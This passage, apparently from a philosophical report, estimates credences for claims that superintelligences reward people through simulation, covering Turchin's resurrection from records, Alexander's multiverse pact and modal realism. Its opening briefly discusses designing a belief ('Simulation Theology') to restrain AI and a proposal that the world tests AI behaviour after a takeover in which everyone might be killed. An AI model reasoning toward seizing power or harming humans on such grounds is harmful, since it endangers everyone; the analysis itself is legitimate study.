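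Habdank tries to limit how much anyone needs to know about the creator. He argues that nobody inside the simulation can know the creator's exact aim, but that we can know what would ruin any training run, such as having no data, or data that is all the same. An AI can therefore be confident about what to avoid even if it is unsure what to promote. This distinction is useful if the world is a training run for human minds. But if it is a test of how an AI behaves after seizing power, as in Matolcsi's proposal, the simulators might get all the data they need from a world in which the AI kills everyone.

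A human who accepted Simulation Theology would also have trouble earning a reward. The creator Habdank describes wants people who would stay devoted even if nobody were watching, and it has no use for devotion that depends on reward or fear.

Habdank does not claim any of this is true. He says he chose humanity as the simulation's purpose because an AI would then stand to lose by harming humans, and he wants experiments to measure whether the belief improves how AI systems behave. Choosing a purpose for its effect on behaviour may be a reasonable way to design a belief for an AI, but it can't show what a real simulator would reward.

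## Three claims assessed from start to finish

A claim about simulated reward can do well on one condition and badly on another, so this section scores each claim on all six in order. The first claim places the superintelligence in our own future, the second in a pact that spans many universes, and the third in a merely possible world. The credence ranges are illustrative rather than measured, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

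### Rebuilding the dead from records

The life-extension researcher Alexey Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, proposes that a future superintelligence bring back the dead by simulating the whole of human history. His method has six steps:

1. The superintelligence collects whatever survives from the past, including writing, video, DNA and brain scans.
2. It simulates history from known starting conditions and steers it towards known results. Homer, for instance, has to write the *Iliad*.
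3. When someone in the simulation dies, it records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and works out only their after-effects.
5. It ends up with an approximate model of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It starts these minds again in an afterlife that at first resembles what their religion led them to expect, and gradually teaches them where they are.

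A simulation of one life already has to include hundreds or thousands of other people, so simulating everybody is less extravagant than it may sound. Each record also helps with more than one person. For example, a record of a town's tower helps in simulating everyone who lived there, because they all knew about it. Turchin thinks the resources of one solar system would be enough to simulate everybody.

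### What survives a death

The main difficulty is therefore missing information rather than computing power. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, estimates that a full description of a brain's connections takes about 10¹⁶ bytes. Everything a person says and does in 70 years comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 5,000 times less. Even a perfect recording of someone's behaviour would therefore not determine how their brain was wired. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* cites a similar figure for the brain, 8,000 terabytes, and calculates that a person who typed every waking moment of their life would leave only about 22 gigabytes.

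Both works argue that the gap is smaller than it looks, because most of what a brain contains isn't personal. Experiments on how much people remember of what they read and see suggest that they store roughly 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. Turchin thinks about 10 megabytes might cover most of what is unique and valuable in a person. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* asks how much information would turn a generic human brain into a particular one. The genetic differences between people fit into at most about 125 megabytes, and in twin studies of thousands of traits, genes account for about half of the variation on average.

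A superintelligence that understood brains in general could thus infer a lot about a person from a blood sample. But it might infer that a woman was anxious without learning what frightened her. The information that made her unique came to only 10 megabytes, but that small size hardly helps if nobody recorded it.

Turchin compares some records to a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from a file but very hard to turn back into the file. Your handwriting, for example, identifies you without showing how your brain produces it. A superintelligence could use such records to check whether a simulated person was you, but it would first have to generate the right candidate. This is one reason to simulate whole lives and compare the results with the evidence.

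On Turchin's strict standard, a copy can differ from the original by no more than a person changes in one night's sleep, which he guesses is about 0.1% of their personal data. On his mild standard, it can differ as much as a person would after forgetting the past year, provided that she and the people who know her would still recognise her. He thinks only the mild standard is realistic for someone rebuilt from records.

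Recognition by other people is a poor test on its own. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, note that a copy designed to meet relatives' expectations becomes easier to make as the relatives forget. Their forgetting does not benefit the dead person. Turchin and Chernyakov also expect that a superintelligence with the resources of one solar system could properly rebuild only people who lived shortly before it and left a large electronic trail, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with the time elapsed.

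### Filling the gaps by chance

Turchin would fill in whatever the records leave out at random. He imagines that Bob wants to bring back his dead friend John, but remembers only that John's surname was Smith or Simpson. Bob tosses a quantum coin to choose. If the many-worlds view is correct, half of the resulting branches contain a John Smith and half a John Simpson. If his friend was really Smith, Smith's measure (his share of the branches) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

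Turchin makes up the loss with a second universe, which is exactly like Bob's except that the friend was called Simpson. The Bob who lives there tosses a coin too:

| | Smith's measure | Simpson's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt in the universe where John was Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rebuilt in the universe where John was Simpson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Each man has the same total measure as before he died. The two Bobs can't communicate, so each relies on the other to do the same, which makes this a form of acausal trade. More unknown facts mean more possible Johns and more universes, but someone in each universe still has to create only one random version and treat him well. If nobody in a universe does so, some John is not recreated, and Turchin hopes that richer civilisations would compensate by creating extra people.

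A commenter called MakoYass objected that people with randomly chosen traits would have skills they never practised and memories that contradict one another. Turchin answers that the chance events should happen during the simulated life instead of being added to the finished mind. John gets his surname at birth and grows up with it, so the rest of his life is consistent with it.

The odds must also match how common each variant was. Suppose John was really Smith in nine out of ten universes with the same records. If every Bob tosses a fair coin, Smith's share falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and Simpson's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The simulators may not be able to work out the right odds from records that fit both men equally well.

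A more serious problem is that an exact copy of a person may come from someone else's records. With one unknown yes-or-no fact, half of the exact copies of Smith come from Smith's own records and half from Simpson's. With 30 such facts there are 2³⁰ possible Johns, and only about one exact copy in a billion comes from the records of the man it matches. The rest come from the records of people who were nearly like him. The trade therefore helps John only if exact similarity is enough for survival, which Turchin accepts. Someone who thinks her own life has to cause the copy's memories gains nothing from the other universes and can hope only for an approximate copy in this one.

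### Scoring the resurrection

Consider a woman alive today who will die before any superintelligence exists and leave an ordinary amount of data.

The estimated probability that a superintelligence will exist is 0.3 to 0.9. Physics seems to allow one, and several companies are trying to build it. A catastrophe or a lasting worldwide ban would lower the range, and if a company succeeded, the probability would be 1.

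The credence for **capacity** is between 0.05 and 0.5. The range is wide because nobody knows how well ordinary records determine a mind. Researchers could find out more by recording a volunteer for years, building a model of her from half the data, and testing it on the other half and on private thoughts she had recorded but not shared. If the model did well, the credence should rise.

**Subject: 0.1 to 0.6.** The superintelligence's records come from her life, so the copy has a causal link to her that a copy in another universe would lack. Turchin suggests that if computers can't be conscious, the superintelligence could put the reconstructed mind into a brain grown from living neurons. But the more of her mind it has to guess, the less reason there is to think that the person who wakes up is her. Better evidence about what consciousness depends on would narrow the range.

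**Location (0.05 to 0.5).** She will be included if the superintelligence reruns all of history, but it may decide not to rerun it. Utilitarians object that it could create new, happy people with fewer resources. Turchin replies that we care for the terminally ill even though replacing them with healthy babies would take fewer resources. He adds that anyone brought back would want their parents back, those parents would want theirs, and so on until everyone had returned.

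A kind superintelligence might also choose not to rerun history, because the simulated people would suffer. Even if it skipped the worst moments, much ordinary pain would remain. Turchin gives the example of a man who has a toothache all night and then decides whether to pay for an implant. The superintelligence can simulate the bad night, or it can pick his decision at random and get a man who is slightly less like the original. This range would be higher if the builders of a superintelligence firmly committed to reviving the dead.

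**Motive.** A superintelligence that rebuilds her probably means well (probability 0.5 to 0.9). Turchin and Chernyakov mention other possible reasons for rebuilding her, such as wanting an accurate model of the past, or satisfying relatives who miss her and would accept a rough likeness. Knowing who controlled the project would change this range most.

**Terms.** The credence that good behaviour would earn a person anything extra is 0.01 to 0.1, because Turchin wants to revive everybody. It is above zero because a superintelligence might depart from his plan and favour kind people, and evidence that its builders wanted this would raise it. For leaving good records, a credence of 0.5 to 0.9 seems reasonable, because a detailed diary and a stored DNA sample would make an accurate copy more likely. A causal decision theorist can agree, since the diary would help to cause the result.

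The same diary could help a cruel AI revive its writer. Turchin argues that refusing to be revived would stop only kind AIs, because a cruel one would ignore the refusal. That is a good reply to someone who only refuses, but a person who burned her diaries would make it harder for either kind of AI to revive her.

Multiplying the six low ends gives a chance of about 1 in 2.7 million for a reward that depends on good behaviour, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1 in 80. For a reward that depends on leaving records, the figures are about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 9. Turchin makes a similar calculation with six conditions of his own, which do not include good behaviour. Identity must survive copying and some errors in the copy, and a future AI must exist and be superintelligent, benevolent and willing to resurrect people. He gives each condition a probability of 0.5 and gets 1 in 64, although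 he suspects that the real chance is higher.

### Scoring Alexander's pact

Alexander's pact promises more to good people than Turchin's resurrection does, but it needs much more to be true.

| Condition | Illustrative credence | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.01 to 0.3 | It needs many real universes and superintelligences that care what happens in universes besides their own | A proof that agents with very different values would reach one bargain |
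| Capacity | 0.001 to 0.1 | A finite member receives no information from Earth and can't search for one person | Discovering that a short, exact description fixes our whole history |
| Subject | 0.01 to 0.3 | Your life doesn't cause the copy's memories | A good argument that similarity is enough for survival |
| Location | 0.1 to 0.5 | The pact means to collect everyone who deserves it, but other simulators may run copies too | A rule for weighting the copies |
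| Motive | 0.01 to 0.2 | Humans can't check whether it keeps its side of the bargain | Evidence that human conduct depends on what it really does |
| Terms | 0.1 to 0.7 | If its values amount to the moral law, people already know roughly what to do | A reason for strong members to give weak ones equal weight |

The product ranges from 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 1,600. Alexander's pact scores better on terms than Turchin's resurrection, but that advantage matters only to a reader who accepts five doubtful conditions. The upper end for capacity depends mostly on the chance that some member has unlimited computing power. A reader who assumes that the superintelligence is finite should use a figure near the lower end.

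Even the upper product gives a causal decision theorist no reason to behave well unless she thinks she may already be in one of the pact's simulations.

### A rewarder that exists because it could

The modal claim is that some possible superintelligence rewards someone exactly like you. If modal realism is true, every possible world exists. A superintelligence could simulate and reward such a person, so in some world a superintelligence does.

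Existence, capacity and motive therefore all get a credence near 1. The superintelligence doesn't have to search for you, because some possible machine has your complete description in its memory by luck. A reason to reject modal realism, or to think that such a machine is impossible, would lower these credences.

The subject condition is harder to meet. The rewarded person may well have experiences, but on Lewis's theory she is your counterpart, not you. As with Alexander's pact, 0.01 to 0.3 seems a fair range for this condition, and an argument that similarity is enough would raise it.

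This report gives no numerical estimate for location. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) call the difficulty of comparing infinitely many real and simulated worlds the "modal realism obstacle". They suggest counting only the simulations in the observable universe. That count is finite, but it leaves out every superintelligence in another possible world, where the modal claim places the reward. They also consider the objection that under modal realism one mind is in every place that fits its existence, so "being in a simulation" loses its definite meaning. You would then be in the computers of both rewarders and punishers.

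We can't assign a number to the terms condition either, because for any conduct, some possible agents would reward it and others would punish it. We could assign the missing numbers only if we had a natural way of weighting possible worlds.

The claim gives you almost no reason to act. Suppose your credence in modal realism is m. If you are kind, your credence that some superintelligence rewards someone exactly like you should be about m. It should also be about m if you are cruel, because some possible superintelligence rewards people who are cruel in just your way. The difference is m − m = 0, so an evidential decision theorist has nothing to gain by being kind, however large the reward. A causal decision theorist also has nothing to gain, since nothing you do affects another world.

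Someone might answer that what matters is how many of your duplicates get the reward. Turchin develops a similar idea in *Back to the Future*. He assumes that everything possible exists. In his scenario, a cruel superintelligence is torturing a person somewhere that kind superintelligences cannot reach. To help her, the kind ones create 1,000 copies of her next moment, in which the pain has stopped. If similarity is enough for survival, she should expect relief with odds of 1,000 to 1.

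He then raises the objection that if everything possible exists, all these copies exist already. He answers that they have very little measure. For every cancer patient there is a universe in which a doctor is about to tell him he is cured, but such universes are so rare that the patient shouldn't expect it. So kind superintelligences have to create more copies to change the proportions.

This answer is sensible, but it shows that the argument needs more than the existence of kind superintelligences. Turchin also has to assume that they control perhaps a million times more computing power than cruel ones. His evidence that cruel ones don't dominate is that most people are not in agony now. Modal realism doesn't imply any such ratio, and Turchin admits that a cruel superintelligence could still win by spending a whole universe's resources on one randomly chosen victim. He suggests that a sufferer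 who is unsure about the philosophy might give the rescue a credence of 10 to 50%. Even if the rescue worked, it would give nobody a reason to behave well, because it would save everyone in unbearable pain.

### Comparing the three

| | Resurrection from records | Alexander's pact | Modal claim, if modal realism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.3 | Near 1 |
| Capacity | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.1 | Near 1 |
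| Subject | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Location | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | No value |
| Motive | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.2 | Near 1 |
| Terms (good behaviour) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | No value |
| Product | 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 80 | 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1,600 | Undefined |
| Conduct it supports | Leaving good records | Being good, on evidential decision theory | None |

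The products exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because few people would choose all the lowest figures or all the highest. They also don't show how the conditions are connected. Someone confident that minds are computations should choose a figure towards the upper end for the "subject" condition in both Turchin's resurrection and Alexander's pact.

The modal claim makes every possible rewarder real without requiring one to be built in our future, but it doesn't favour the rewarders that have any connection with you, so it implies nothing about what will happen to you. Turchin's resurrection requires a particular machine to be built in our future, but that machine could hold your letters. There is some reason to expect that the easier it is for a rewarder to exist, the less you can infer about yourself from its existence.

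Turchin and Chernyakov notice a related trade-off among methods of resurrection. The more advanced methods are more likely to work, they say, but it is less likely that anyone could ever use them. Tipler's infinite computer, for instance, could revive you without any records, but only if the universe collapses in the right way.

Everett's many-worlds interpretation leaves your prospects of being rewarded about the same as in a single universe. It implies, with almost no further assumptions, that a rewarder exists in some future branch, where it could still read our records. But branches have weights, and your prospects depend on the total weight of the branches that contain a rewarder. You would still be uncertain whether you will find yourself in one of them, even if you were sure they exist.

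An infinite universe is a better counterexample. If it looks much the same everywhere, superintelligences almost certainly exist, and unlike Lewis's worlds, it offers a natural way to count people. If a large fraction of people like you live in simulations, you are probably in one. So a rewarder's existence can be almost guaranteed and still be relevant to you, although what the simulator wants from you remains as uncertain as before.

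### Common errors

The most common error is to treat "could" as "will". Turchin and Chernyakov write in their abstract that some form of resurrection "seems plausible" given enough technological progress, but in the highlights just below, they call it "inevitable". Yet one of their own requirements is that our descendants will want to bring back the dead, which technology can't guarantee. Listing many methods doesn't help much, since nearly all of them need someone who wants to do this. A useful check is to ask who would run the simulation and what else they could do with the same resources.

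Another error is to count copies without a measure. A billion simulations of you and one biological original give odds of a billion to one that you are simulated only if every copy counts equally, which Turchin and colleagues question. Like Bostrom with his copper wires, they imagine splitting one computer into two, each running the same mind on half the energy. The number of copies then depends on whether one counts this as one computer or two, so they propose weighting minds by the energy their computations use. If each simulation uses a millionth of the energy of a brain, a billion simulations give odds of only 1,000 to 1 that you are simulated. With a thousand simulations, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 that you are the original.

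Weighting by energy is only a conjecture. Oddly, it implies that a superintelligence could make you more likely to be in its simulation by running you on hardware that wastes energy, and the paper suggests that some might do so deliberately. Still, the example shows that the same large number of copies can support opposite conclusions under different weightings. If an argument gives only the number of copies, a reader should work out the odds under at least one other weighting before trusting it.

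People also grant a premise for the sake of argument and then forget that they granted it. Turchin and Chernyakov make this mistake when they list among their highlights that the problem of personal identity "will be solved in the future". Even if it is solved, the solution might be that no copy is ever you, in which case their methods would revive nobody. Turchin avoids the mistake in *Digital Immortality*. He also leaves the problem to future science there, but his estimate of the chance of success includes a factor of 0.5 for the possibility that identity doesn't survive copying.

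This mistake is easier to make with the modal claim than with the others, because its scores for existence, capacity and motive are near 1 only if modal realism is true. Suppose a woman gives modal realism a credence of 0.01. She assumes it is true, concludes that a rewarder certainly exists, and then estimates from the number of computers in the observable universe that she has a 0.2 chance of being in its simulation. She should have multiplied by 0.01. She should also have kept assuming modal realism when she assessed the location condition, even though it would have given her no probability there.
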